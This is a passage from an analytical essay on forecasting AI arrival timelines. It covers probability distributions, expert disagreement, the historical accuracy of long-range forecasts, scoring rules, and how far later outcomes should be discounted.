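The usual smooth curve for products like these is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. A forecaster sets it with two numbers, the median wait and sigma, which measures how far the wait is likely to stray from the median as a multiple. With a median of 8 years and a sigma of 1.2, about two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 3.3 of the median in either direction (e^1.2 = 3.3), or from 2.4 to 27 years. The other summary numbers are

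- mode: 8 × e^(−1.2²) = 8 × 0.237, or about 2 years,
- mean: 8 × e^(1.2²/2) = 8 × 2.05, or about 16 years, and
- 80% interval: 8 divided and multiplied by 4.65, or about 2 to 37 years.

There is only about a 12% chance that the event happens by the mode (the single most likely date), and a 22% chance that it takes more than 20 years.

Both Kokotajlo and Ord put more probability on distant dates than a lognormal would. Ord's median was about 12 years away when he wrote, and his interval started at 3 years. A lognormal curve through those two points would put the top of the interval at 48 years, because 12 is four times 3 and 48 is four times 12. Ord put it at 100 years, about twice that. Kokotajlo's interval started about one year out and his median was four years out, so a lognormal would end around 2042, but his interval ended after 2050. The multiplied errors that produce a lognormal therefore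 explain only part of their tails. The rest presumably covers the chance that the whole approach is mistaken, for instance because AI needs a new idea that nobody has had.

### Narrow and broad forecasts

Kokotajlo is one of the best-known forecasters with short AI timelines, yet his early-2026 forecast for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was very broad. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. For superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, a reader of Ord's essay calculated from the AI Futures Project's figures that Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195.

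Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved much earlier. In November, Mother Jones quoted him saying that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", meaning a burst of progress in which AI rapidly improves AI. The AI Futures Project's November range of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 replaces the early-2026 figures. But an even chance for 2027 is still compatible with a long tail, and the quote doesn't show how much probability he now puts after 2050. Mother Jones reports that some sceptics found METR's redacted study, the most influential new evidence, too thin to support conclusions like his.

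Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much narrower forecast in February 2025, saying that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". By contrast, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has given a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each drew a probability curve for when AI would be able to replace 99% of that year's fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, and differences of definition can't explain the gap because all three were dating the same event. Ord points out that the three curves have the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts, and that they overlap a lot. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's curve had shifted later and Erdil's earlier.

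Ord concludes that a broad distribution is "the correct epistemic response to the lasting expert disagreement". His main argument is that someone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that the people who disagree with her see more clearly than she does, even though they are as well informed as she is and, he says, turn out to be right about half the time. He also argues that many experts themselves hold broad distributions, so someone who defers to them would end up with a broad distribution too, even if they all agreed on the median.

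The redacted evidence is a good test of Ord's main argument, because a person who knows something others don't has a reason to trust her own judgment over theirs. Someone inside Anthropic might therefore have been justified in making a narrow forecast. But METR saw the evidence and reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it. Inside knowledge may justify shifting the whole distribution earlier, but it doesn't yet seem to justify a narrow one.

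Ryan Greenblatt has considered deferring to other experts and mostly declined. He gives about a 25% chance to full automation of AI R&D within two and a half years and 50% within five. He replied to Ord that deferring doesn't move him much towards longer timelines, though he concedes that the arguments for his view aren't clear-cut. Deferring makes his distribution a bit wider and its median a bit later, and it also raises his probability of very early arrival. He and Ord disagree mostly about what to do with such a forecast, which a later section covers.

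Greenblatt can be right about his median while Ord is right about the tail. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to arrival within five years and 3% to arrival after 2050, and the people she disagrees with give 20% and 40%. If she gives their view 10% weight, her five-year figure falls only from 50% to 47%, but her figure for after 2050 more than doubles, from 3% to 6.7%. Even a forecaster who is very confident in her own judgement should let other experts' views strongly influence the probability she gives to distant decades, because her own number there is so small.

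Ord's argument doesn't determine where the middle of the distribution should go. He puts it at 2038 based on his own reading of the evidence, but someone who accepts everything he says about disagreement could still choose 2031 or 2045. A broad distribution can still give some years more probability than others. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" summarizes Kokotajlo's distribution better than "four years" does, but admits that it understates how much information the curve contains.

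### Combining several models

Ord suggests that a forecaster could do a lot worse than mix the three 2023 curves. To mix models, she gives each one a weight for how likely it is to be the right description, and then takes the weighted average of their probabilities for each date. The safety team could do this with the three methods worked above:

- **Trend.** The nine waits for targets of one, ten and a hundred work-years in the first table, each equally likely. Weight 40%.
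- **Compute.** The forecaster who is unsure how many tenfold increases AI needs. Weight 30%.
- **Constant chance.** 5% a year from the end of 2026. Weight 30%.

| By the end of | Trend | Compute | Constant chance | Mixture | Mixture with 10% for "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 56% | 30% | 14% | 36% | 32% |
| 2036 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 70% | 63% |
| 2046 | 100% | 90% | 64% | 86% | 78% |
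| 2056 | 100% | 100% | 79% | 94% | 84% |

The mixture reaches 50% at the end of 2031. The team should not average the three medians, which are August 2029, mid-2035 and mid-2040, because a date halfway between the medians of two disagreeing models may be unlikely under both. Here the weighted average is in 2034, more than two years too late.

After 2048, all of the remaining probability comes from the constant-chance model. Giving that model 15% instead of 30% would have halved the team's probability for the years after 2056. The weights for the other two models mainly affect the near-term dates. The team should therefore spend some of its time on the model it likes least, because that model determines how much the team prepares for the 2050s.

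The weights should change as time passes. If the event has not happened by the end of 2036, the trend model is ruled out, because it gave that outcome no chance. The compute and constant-chance models then have weights of 40% and 60%, and the chance of arrival in the next ten years is 54%, down from 70% for the ten years from the end of 2026. A fixed 5% could not be updated in this way after a decade without the event.

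Models that share an input should get less combined weight than independent ones. The AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons to set the compute requirement in its original model, so giving weight to both that model and a plain extrapolation of time horizons partly counts the same evidence twice. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to research ability, both would be wrong. Expert surveys overlap with the other methods too, because the experts have seen METR's time horizon plot.

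The last column allows for the possibility that every model on the list is wrong. The team gives the whole mixture 90% of the weight and assigns the other 10% to "never". The median moves by only one year, to the end of 2032, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from 36% to 32%. However, the probability of no arrival by the end of 2056 rises from 6% to 16%. The allowance therefore barely matters to someone planning for the next three years, but it matters much more to a young person planning a career.

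How large should the allowance be? The published forecasts leave quite different amounts for dates after 2050:

- Kokotajlo left more than 10% in early 2026, for a very demanding milestone, though the AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown.
- Ord leaves roughly a third, if the upper half of his curve follows a lognormal between his median and his 100-year mark.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's panel leaves about 60%, of which 20% is for after 2100 or never.

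Anyone making an unconditional forecast should start higher than Kokotajlo's figure, because a treaty or a long pause could delay AI by decades even if it is technically easy. The November evidence supports a lower figure. For a team that takes METR's study seriously, 15% for "after 2050 or never" seems to me too low to be safe, and 60% too high to fit the progress of 2026. A figure between 20% and 30% allows for the trend breaking without assuming that it will.

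The team's mixture assigns 18% to arrival after 2050 or never, just under that range. Increasing the allowance for "never" from 10% to 15% brings this share to 22% and puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 at 30%, the figure the team started with. The other 70% then divides into about 29% for 2030–2036, 14% for 2037–2046, 6% for 2047–2056, and 20% for later or never.

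## How accuracy changes as forecasts reach further ahead

The safety team now gives about a 14% chance to automated AI R&D arriving between 2037 and 2046. How much it should trust that figure depends on how well people have predicted events ten or twenty years ahead. Few researchers have checked, because they had to wait that long to see whether the predictions were right.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

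The best evidence comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts in 1988 and 1997. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock picked events that happen slowly and fairly rarely to give the forecasters a chance of doing well. Over 25 years, the answer was "yes" for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

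The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. A score of 0.25 is easy to beat when most answers are "no", so the researchers also scored a rule that gave every question the base rate, the overall frequency of "yes" answers. They calculated the base rate with hindsight, which made the rule harder to beat.

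| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate for every question | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate for every question | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

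On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was a third of the base rate's at ten years and half of it at 25. On borders, the forecasters' error was about two thirds of the base rate's at ten years and seven eighths of it at 25. Error grew 2.5 times as fast each year on borders as on nuclear weapons, and specialists had no advantage on borders.

The nuclear specialists were better than other forecasters at distinguishing countries that would acquire nuclear weapons from those that wouldn't. On average, they gave a 72% chance within 25 years to the countries that did and 9% to those that didn't, while other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand what causes borders to change.

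Forecasting AI resembles both. The growth of computing power depends on physical and financial limits that specialists can study, but a treaty, a war over chip factories or a public backlash is closer to a border dispute. A planner who thinks the 2040s depend mainly on politics should expect forecasting skill to fade at the faster rate.

The study has serious weaknesses, which its authors list. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. The period was also fairly calm. The authors fitted a curve to the border scores that falls to coin-toss accuracy just after 50 years, but the curve rests on data from only three horizons.

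A single event can determine which group of forecasters scores better. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. None were used, so the specialists scored better. Had any been used, they would have scored worse. The arrival of automated AI R&D is also a single event, so the outcome alone will be weak evidence of who reasoned well.

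The study also found a common mistake in how people extend a forecast. Under the constant-chance model from the last section, a 10% chance in five years becomes 41% in 25 years, but most people who started at 10% or more raised their later figures by less than the model implies. Suppose an AI forecaster gives 20% for the next five years and 30% for the next 25. A constant chance would give 67% over 25 years, so her 30% implies that the yearly chance falls from about 4.4% to 0.7% after the fifth year. She may have a reason to expect that, such as companies running out of money, but she should check that she isn't just staying close to her first number.

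The average of several people's forecasts beat the typical individual's forecast at every horizon, by the most at 25 years. At that range, a simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate method built to combine people's different information, which suggests that much of the disagreement was random error. A planner who needs a forecast for the 2040s should therefore ask several people and average their answers.

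### Why older forecasts teach so little

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for old forecasts of this length to grade and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The sources available to Muehlhauser had figures for other years but not for 2000.

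Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so being right half the time could reflect good judgement or wild overconfidence. Nobody had made simple forecasts for comparison, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful. When one method seemed to beat another, it was hard to say why without a randomised trial. A good record on other topics also might not carry over to the questions a funder asks.

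Muehlhauser found that the accuracy of expert predictions in Tetlock's 2005 work had fallen *towards* chance at five years ahead, but by less than he had assumed, though people sometimes cite the work as proof that such predictions are no better than chance. Most of its "long-term" forecasts covered only three to five years.

In a 2025 chapter, *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?*, David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt ask whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long range. According to *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they find that near-term forecasts can be informative but are fragile when conditions change. Vivalt's earlier work on aid programmes found that results in one place are a poor guide to results in another. Similarly, lessons from forecasting AI benchmark scores may stop applying once AI does much of the research.

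Bernard also measured how quickly predictions get worse. In a post for the research group Rethink Priorities, he used eight randomised trials of aid programmes, including cash grants and deworming, that had followed people for 5 to 20 years. He used a statistical method to predict the later effects from the earlier surveys, then compared the predictions with what happened. The squared error rose by 0.0009 for each extra year of horizon, with a 95% confidence interval (−0.0013 to 0.0031) that includes zero. This is encouraging for slow-moving effects in stable conditions, but AI development will probably be less steady than the effects of these aid programmes.

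### Accuracy on forecasting platforms

Forecasting websites have scored far more questions, though mostly short-range ones. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, used data from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record and score their own predictions. On both sites, forecasts on the same question were less accurate the earlier people made them. But questions that took longer to settle were not clearly harder than those that settled quickly.

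The probable reason is that people tend to write long-range questions about things they think they can predict and avoid those that look hopeless. The choice of questions can matter a lot. In Bernard's trials, the yearly rise in error was about three times as large when he did not hold the question fixed. A site could therefore show flat accuracy across horizons even if each forecaster on it gets less accurate further ahead. Comparing early and late forecasts on the same question is more reliable.

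In an older snapshot of Metaculus scores, the community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.112 a month before questions resolved, 0.145 a year before and 0.278 five years before. The five-year score is worse than always forecasting 50%, but it is based on only eight questions.

AI questions were harder. Six months before the answer was known, the community scored 0.240 on 21 AI questions, against 0.127 on all questions. However, Metaculus's own separately computed forecast scored 0.119 on the same AI questions. On a larger set of 64 AI questions, the community scored 0.207, clearly better than a coin toss.

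### The record of AI forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast that automated AI R&D will arrive in 2045, but some shorter-range AI predictions can now be checked. The AI Futures Project graded its *AI 2027* scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about two thirds of the predicted pace.

This doesn't show that the group's forecasts were too early, because if the scenario was at the fast 80th percentile, events should turn out slower about four times in five. Anyone grading a scenario needs to know where it sat in its authors' distribution.

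By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates AI progress. Cotra, an experienced AI forecaster, reached a similar conclusion about her own forecasts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The panel's underestimates of benchmark scores are a reason to move its 2050 date for AGI earlier, but they don't show by how much, and applying the same correction would go too far. An expert could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about AGI if she also overestimated how much benchmark skill would help with ordinary work.

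A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to guess which way she will next change her probability that advanced AI will arrive by a fixed date, such as the end of 2035. If she expects to raise it next year, she should raise it now. If her published dates keep moving in the same direction, that suggests she has been responding to evidence too slowly.

Medians need more care because they move later as time passes without the event. Under the constant-chance model, the median is always 13.5 years away, so its date moves a year later every year even if the model is exactly right.

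The average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five, which suggests that forecasters initially gave far too little probability to early dates. Forecasts have since moved in both directions. The Metaculus median was back above six years away in September 2026, while the AI Futures Project moved its dates later until January 2026 and has moved them earlier since.

Forecasts haven't been consistently biased in one direction. At the start of the decade, forecasters as a group gave dates that were much too late, and expert panels still seem to underestimate benchmark results. But the best-known forecasters of early arrival have revised their dates both earlier and later.

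Wider evidence is just as mixed. Rethink Priorities found that people on Metaculus and PredictionBook seemed to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve "yes", especially at longer range. Tetlock's forecasters overestimated the 25-year chance of new nuclear powers by about six percentage points and underestimated the chance of border changes by about three.

A fixed correction such as "add five years to every expert's date" has no good support. Planners should instead expect that a careful forecaster's median may move two or three years within one year, and be wary of any plan that works only if today's median is right.

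### Pulling a forecast towards a base rate

When a forecaster has less skill at long range, she should rely less on her detailed model of events and more on how often events of that kind happen. A simple way to do this is

p = s × model + (1 − s) × base rate,

where p is the final probability and s is the weight she gives her model, between 0 and 1. The weight s falls as the forecast horizon grows.

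*When Decay Meets Stakes* models forecasting skill as s = e^(−kh), where h is the number of years ahead and k is how fast skill fades. With k at 0.05, which the essay uses only as an illustration, skill is about 0.8 at five years, 0.5 at 15 and 0.3 at 25.

Bernard's trials suggest a slower fall. In his model, the weight on a prediction is the variance of true effects (0.054) divided by the sum of that variance and the prediction's error variance, which grows by 0.0009 a year. At 20 years the weight is 0.054 ÷ (0.054 + 0.018), or 75%. The 20-year weight is 47% if error variance grows as fast as the top of his confidence interval. The right curve for AI is unknown, so the safety team should try several.

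The formula works best when applied to the chance that the event happens in a given decade if it hasn't happened before then. Applying it to the total chance of arrival by a date can make that chance fall as the date gets later, which is impossible. For example, mixing a model that gives a 100% chance of arrival by 2036 with a 5% yearly base rate would give an 88% chance of arrival by 2036 and only 82% by 2046.

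Suppose two forecasters accept the 5% yearly base rate, which is 40% a decade, and the values of s above. Alice thinks that current methods will either succeed soon or stall. She gives 90% to arrival by the end of 2036, and then only 10% in each later decade if it hasn't happened. Ben thinks AI needs hardware that nobody can build before about 2040. He gives 10% by the end of 2036 and 90% in each later decade. For 2037–2046, if the event hasn't happened by then, their adjusted chances are

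- Alice: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%
- Ben: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

Doing the same for each decade, and multiplying by the chance that the event hasn't happened yet, gives these distributions:

| Period | s | Alice's model | Alice, adjusted | Ben's model | Ben, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 0.8 | 90% | 80% | 10% | 16% |
| 2037–2046 | 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 81% | 55% |
| 2047–2056 | 0.3 | 1% | 5% | 8% | 16% |
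| Later or never | – | 8% | 10% | 1% | 13% |

The adjustment makes 2037–2046 five times as likely for Alice and much less likely for Ben. Less skill means spreading probability more widely, and whether a given decade gains or loses probability depends on where the model had concentrated it. Ignoring the 2040s because we can't predict them treats not knowing when an event will happen as knowing that it won't happen then.

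The same mistake can appear in a calculation. If Ben only multiplied his 90% by 0.5, he would get 45%, which implies a 55% chance that the decade passes without the event. Losing confidence in his model gives him no reason to believe that. He also has to add the base rate, weighted by the other 0.5.

At long range, the result depends heavily on the base rate. Alice's 25% estimate would become 14% if she used a base rate of 2% a year (18% a decade), and 38% if she used 10% a year (65% a decade). She should therefore calculate her estimate under more than one base rate and show the range.

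The safety team's mixture already includes much of this adjustment, because it contains the constant-chance model and doubles that model's weight if nothing has happened by the end of 2036. If the team also pulled the mixture towards the same 5% base rate, it would count that evidence twice.

This adjustment differs from a better-known one for the effects of present actions. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* examines the objection that the very distant effects of our actions may be nearly impossible to predict. Bernard's model addresses this objection by pulling each predicted effect towards zero, because he assumes that a randomly chosen programme does no good on average. Distant effects therefore always shrink, to a tenth of the original prediction after 561 years. A forecast of when a technology will arrive is not pulled towards zero, because the base rate for a major technology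 arriving in a given decade is well above zero.

### Scoring a forecast before the answer is known

The Brier score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose the safety team believes there is a 30% chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2029. If it reports 30%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it reports the 56% planning weight from the first section, its expected score is 0.28, which is worse.

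The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. It penalizes forecasters much more heavily than the Brier score does for nearly ruling out something that then happens. For such an event, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 4.6 and one who gave it 10% scores 2.3, while their Brier scores are much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because society badly needs forecasters not to dismiss them. It suits the tail of an AI timeline for the same reason.

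A forecast over dates can be partly scored before the event happens, because it gives a probability for every year that has already passed. In early 2026, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that expert-level AI would arrive by January 2029. A hypothetical sceptic gave 5%. If the date passes without such an AI, the sceptic's Brier score is better, at 0.0025 against Kokotajlo's 0.078. This is only weak evidence for her, because she gave that outcome a 95% chance and he gave it 72%. An observer who had been undecided between them should move only to about 57% in her favour. If the AI does arrive by then, the observer should move to about 85% in Kokotajlo's favour, because he gave that outcome more than five times the probability she did.

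Scoring only the questions that have resolved can badly distort measures of accuracy. A question such as "Will this happen by 2050?" can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only in 2050. Suppose a site has 100 such questions, and 30 of the events will happen by 2050, ten of them by 2035. One forecaster gives every question 30%, which matches the overall rate, and another gives every question 90%. In 2035 only the ten "yes" questions have resolved, so the second forecaster scores better.

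| When the site scores them | Questions scored | Forecaster who said 30% | Forecaster who said 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035, resolved questions only | 10 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 2050, all questions | 100 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

In 2035 the overconfident forecaster looks almost perfect, and the site would report her as its best long-range forecaster. To avoid this, a site can ask at the start for the chance of arrival by each of several dates, such as 2030, 2035 and 2040. In 2035 it can then score the 2035 forecast for every question, counting anything that hasn't arrived as a "no".

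Leaderboards also overrepresent short-range questions, because those resolve first. In the Metaculus snapshot above, 1,463 questions had a forecast from one month before the answer and only eight had one from five years before. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament that produced the first superforecasters, mostly asked about events one to six months away. The Forecasting Research Institute included superforecasters in its 2022 tournament on existential risks, and its announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks* says their record is of "predictive accuracy over short time horizons".

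Short-range skill may still help at long range. The nuclear specialists were more accurate at five years, and their accuracy fell more slowly afterwards. But the border specialists' expertise didn't improve their forecasts at any range, so a planner shouldn't assume that someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well will predict the 2040s equally well.

A planner can also look for leading indicators, nearer events that bear on the distant one. *When Decay Meets Stakes* suggests linking questions in a chain, so that the answer to a 2030 question changes the forecast for 2035, and measuring how accuracy falls from one link to the next. Long chains are fragile, since five independent links that each have an 80% chance of holding have only a 33% chance of all holding. Links that share a cause will do better.

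An indicator is useful only if rival models give it different probabilities. The safety team could ask each of its three models, before the middle of 2027, how likely it is that METR's doubling time will have slowed to more than six months. Say the trend model gives 20%, the compute model 60% and the constant-chance model, which has no view on doubling times, 40%. If the slowdown happens, the team multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave, then divides by the total:

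- trend: 40% × 0.2 = 8, which becomes 21%
- compute: 30% × 0.6 = 18, which becomes 47%
- constant chance: 30% × 0.4 = 12, which becomes 32%

The new weights alone lower the mixture's chance of arrival by the end of 2029 from 36% to 30%. The team has to write down the three probabilities before it sees METR's figures, because afterwards it could easily choose numbers that left its forecast unchanged.

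## Whether later outcomes should count for less

The safety team could decide that an outcome between 2037 and 2046 matters less than one in 2028, regardless of how likely it thinks arrival in those later years is. Economists express this kind of judgement as a discount rate, the yearly rate at which the weight of a later benefit or harm falls. At a rate of r, an outcome t years away gets a weight of e^(−rt).

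| Discount rate | Cut in weight after 5 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 3% | 14% | 36% | 59% |
| 5% | 22% | 53% | 78% |

Economists commonly apply discount rates of several percent a year to climate damage and public policy. At 3 to 5%, an outcome loses between a third and a half of its weight if it comes 15 years later. The team's earlier assumption that its work does three times as much good if AI arrives early implies a larger reduction, of two thirds.

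People discount later outcomes because they care less about things simply for being later, because people will be richer by then, because a catastrophe might come first, and because nobody is sure of the right discount rate. These reasons apply to AI arrival dates to very different extents.

### The Ramsey formula

The standard formula takes its name from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked in 1928 how much of its output a nation should save:

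r = δ + ηg

- r is the discount rate for money and the goods it buys.
- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, which is how much less a benefit counts each year purely because it comes later.
- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as they get richer. If η is 1, a person who is twice as rich gains half as much from it. If η is 2, she gains a quarter as much.
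- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

If people get 2% richer each year and η is 1.5, an extra pound loses 3% of its value each year. A δ of 1% brings the discount rate to 4%.

Economists who use the same formula can still reach very different discount rates. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, used about 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5.5%. A pound of damage a century from now is worth 25 pence today at Stern's rate and less than half a penny at Nordhaus's.

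The growth term, ηg, applies only to things that people value less as they get richer. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, accept that a pound now is better than a pound in ten years, but point out that joy and sadness don't lose value in this way. If AI's main effect were to raise everyone's income by 10%, growth would be a good reason to give that gain less weight the later it came. Growth is a poor reason to give less weight to whether people survive or still control their governments.

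Being richer may even make survival more valuable relative to money. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) cites work by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones, who argue that richer societies spend a larger share of their income on health because, as people get richer, extra consumption loses value but extra years of life don't. A team trying to prevent a catastrophe should therefore leave ηg out of its value weights. It can still apply ηg to its costs, since a funder who will be richer in 2040 gives up less by paying then.

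### Is it fair to care less about later people?

Without the growth term, most of the argument is about δ. Ramsey (1928) assumed it was zero. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination", though he included such a rate in a later part of the same paper. According to HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise*, the economist Arthur Pigou already thought that impatience was a personal weakness that had no place in judgements about what is good for society.

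Greaves and colleagues ask readers to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. They think we should clearly save the two. Someone whose δ is above 0.77% a year has to save the one, because at 0.77% a harm loses half its weight over the extra 90 years.

Derek Parfit and Tyler Cowen argued in a 1992 essay against counting later outcomes for less just because they are later. They imagined a young person dying of cancer because Cleopatra had wanted a second dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life in Cleopatra's time would count for as much as several hundred million today. They also argued that people who discount for time usually have some other reason in mind, such as uncertainty or growing wealth, and should account for that reason directly. Uncertainty doesn't grow by the same percentage every year, and future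 people may not be richer.

Economists sometimes add δ to keep total welfare finite. If infinitely many future generations count equally, the total can be infinite, and HET Website notes that infinite totals can't be ranked. But a small yearly chance of extinction also keeps the total finite, without making anyone's suffering count for less.

The best-known defence of a positive δ appeals to how people behave. They borrow at interest and spend money they could have saved, and market interest rates reflect those choices. On this view, a government that sets δ to zero replaces its citizens' preferences with a philosopher's. The economist Kenneth Arrow added that setting δ to zero can require absurd sacrifices. In a simple version of Ramsey's model with a constant return on investment, it implies that society should save a fraction 1/η of its income, or two thirds if η is 1.5.

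The appeal to behaviour is weak support for discounting other people's lives. Someone who would rather have a holiday this year than next is choosing for herself, and her choice doesn't imply that a stranger's death matters less in 2043. Arrow's objection is harder to dismiss. Parfit and Cowen replied that it shows a limit to how much morality can demand of us, which we can accept without believing that later suffering is less bad.

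Other defenders appeal to special ties. Parents may care more about their children than about strangers, and perhaps each generation may care more about people close to it in time than about remote descendants. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites Harry Lloyd's appeal to pure time preference and a similar appeal by Andreas Mogensen based on partiality. Parfit and Cowen accepted that we may do more for those close to us, but denied that this excuses inflicting grave harm on people further away.

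Special ties to people alive today make little difference over 15 years, because most of the people affected are already alive. At about 130 million births a year, roughly a fifth of the people living 15 years from now haven't been born yet. A planner who gave them half the weight of everyone else would cut the value of an outcome at that date by about 10%, equivalent to discounting at 0.7% a year. To reach a rate near 3%, she would also have to care less about people already alive when they are older.

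### Catastrophe before arrival

Even someone with no pure time preference may discount the future because humanity might not survive to see it. Stern's 0.1% was an allowance for extinction. A constant yearly chance of catastrophe has the same mathematical effect as a discount rate, because the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), where h is the yearly risk.

For the next few decades, this discount is small on most estimates. In 2020 Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six by 2100. Spread evenly over that period, the risk is about 0.2% a year, or 3% over 15 years.

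The forecast may already include even that 3%. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 1% chance each year of a war or pandemic that ends AI development for good. The chance of reaching the end of 2041 without one, halfway through the team's 2037–2046 period, is then 86%.

- If the team's 14% for that period assumes no such catastrophe, the chance of arrival is 14% × 0.86 = 12%.
- If the team has already counted catastrophes in its "later or never" share, 14% is correct. Discounting by another 1% a year would wrongly cut it to 12%.

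The team set aside 15% for "never" to cover whatever its models had left out, so it should leave catastrophe out of its discount rate. Counting the risk twice would cut the weight on arrival between 2047 and 2056 by 22%. Bostrom likewise models the chance of dying separately, so his discount rate excludes any preference for having good things early in case we don't live to enjoy them.

Risk from AI itself is especially easy to count twice, and it makes up a large part of Ord's one in six. The team's 30% for arrival by the end of 2029 already includes the possibility that AI arrives in 2028 and kills everyone, so that possibility has already lowered the probability of arrival in the 2040s. A discount rate that includes AI risk would reduce the weight of late arrival a second time.

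Thorstad uses catastrophe risk to question how much the long-term future is worth. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if the risk is 20% per century and 999v if it is 0.1%.

In this model, cutting the current century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whatever the starting level. Halving it is worth half a century, whether from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The first cut removes ten times as many percentage points, but it protects a future that is only a tenth as long.

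If later centuries are better than earlier ones, pessimism about existential risk weakens the case for reducing it even more. Suppose the value of a century rises in proportion to how many centuries have passed. Cutting the current century's risk by a tenth is then worth half as much as the current century if the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much if it is 0.2%.

The main exception is what Thorstad and others call the time of perils, a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 centuries. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, economic growth or settling other planets will end the danger soon enough.

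Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the high level of risk, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage it, because he thinks the question is too large for his paper. But anyone planning for advanced AI has to consider it. If a good transition would make humanity safe for a very long time, the outcome could be worth far more than four centuries, but Thorstad's argument applies in full if the risk would stay at 20% per century.

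Thorstad suggests that people who doubt the importance of the far future could rely on this kind of risk instead of pure time preference. That works over thousands of years, but over 15 years, a 20% risk per century reduces the weight of an outcome by only about 3%. His argument can therefore change whether someone should work on AI risk or global poverty, but it barely affects how much weight to give advanced AI arriving in 2043 compared with 2028.

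### When the rate itself is uncertain

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that a planner who thinks the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% should average the weights that the two rates produce, rather than use the average rate of 4%. The result behaves like a discount rate that falls over time.

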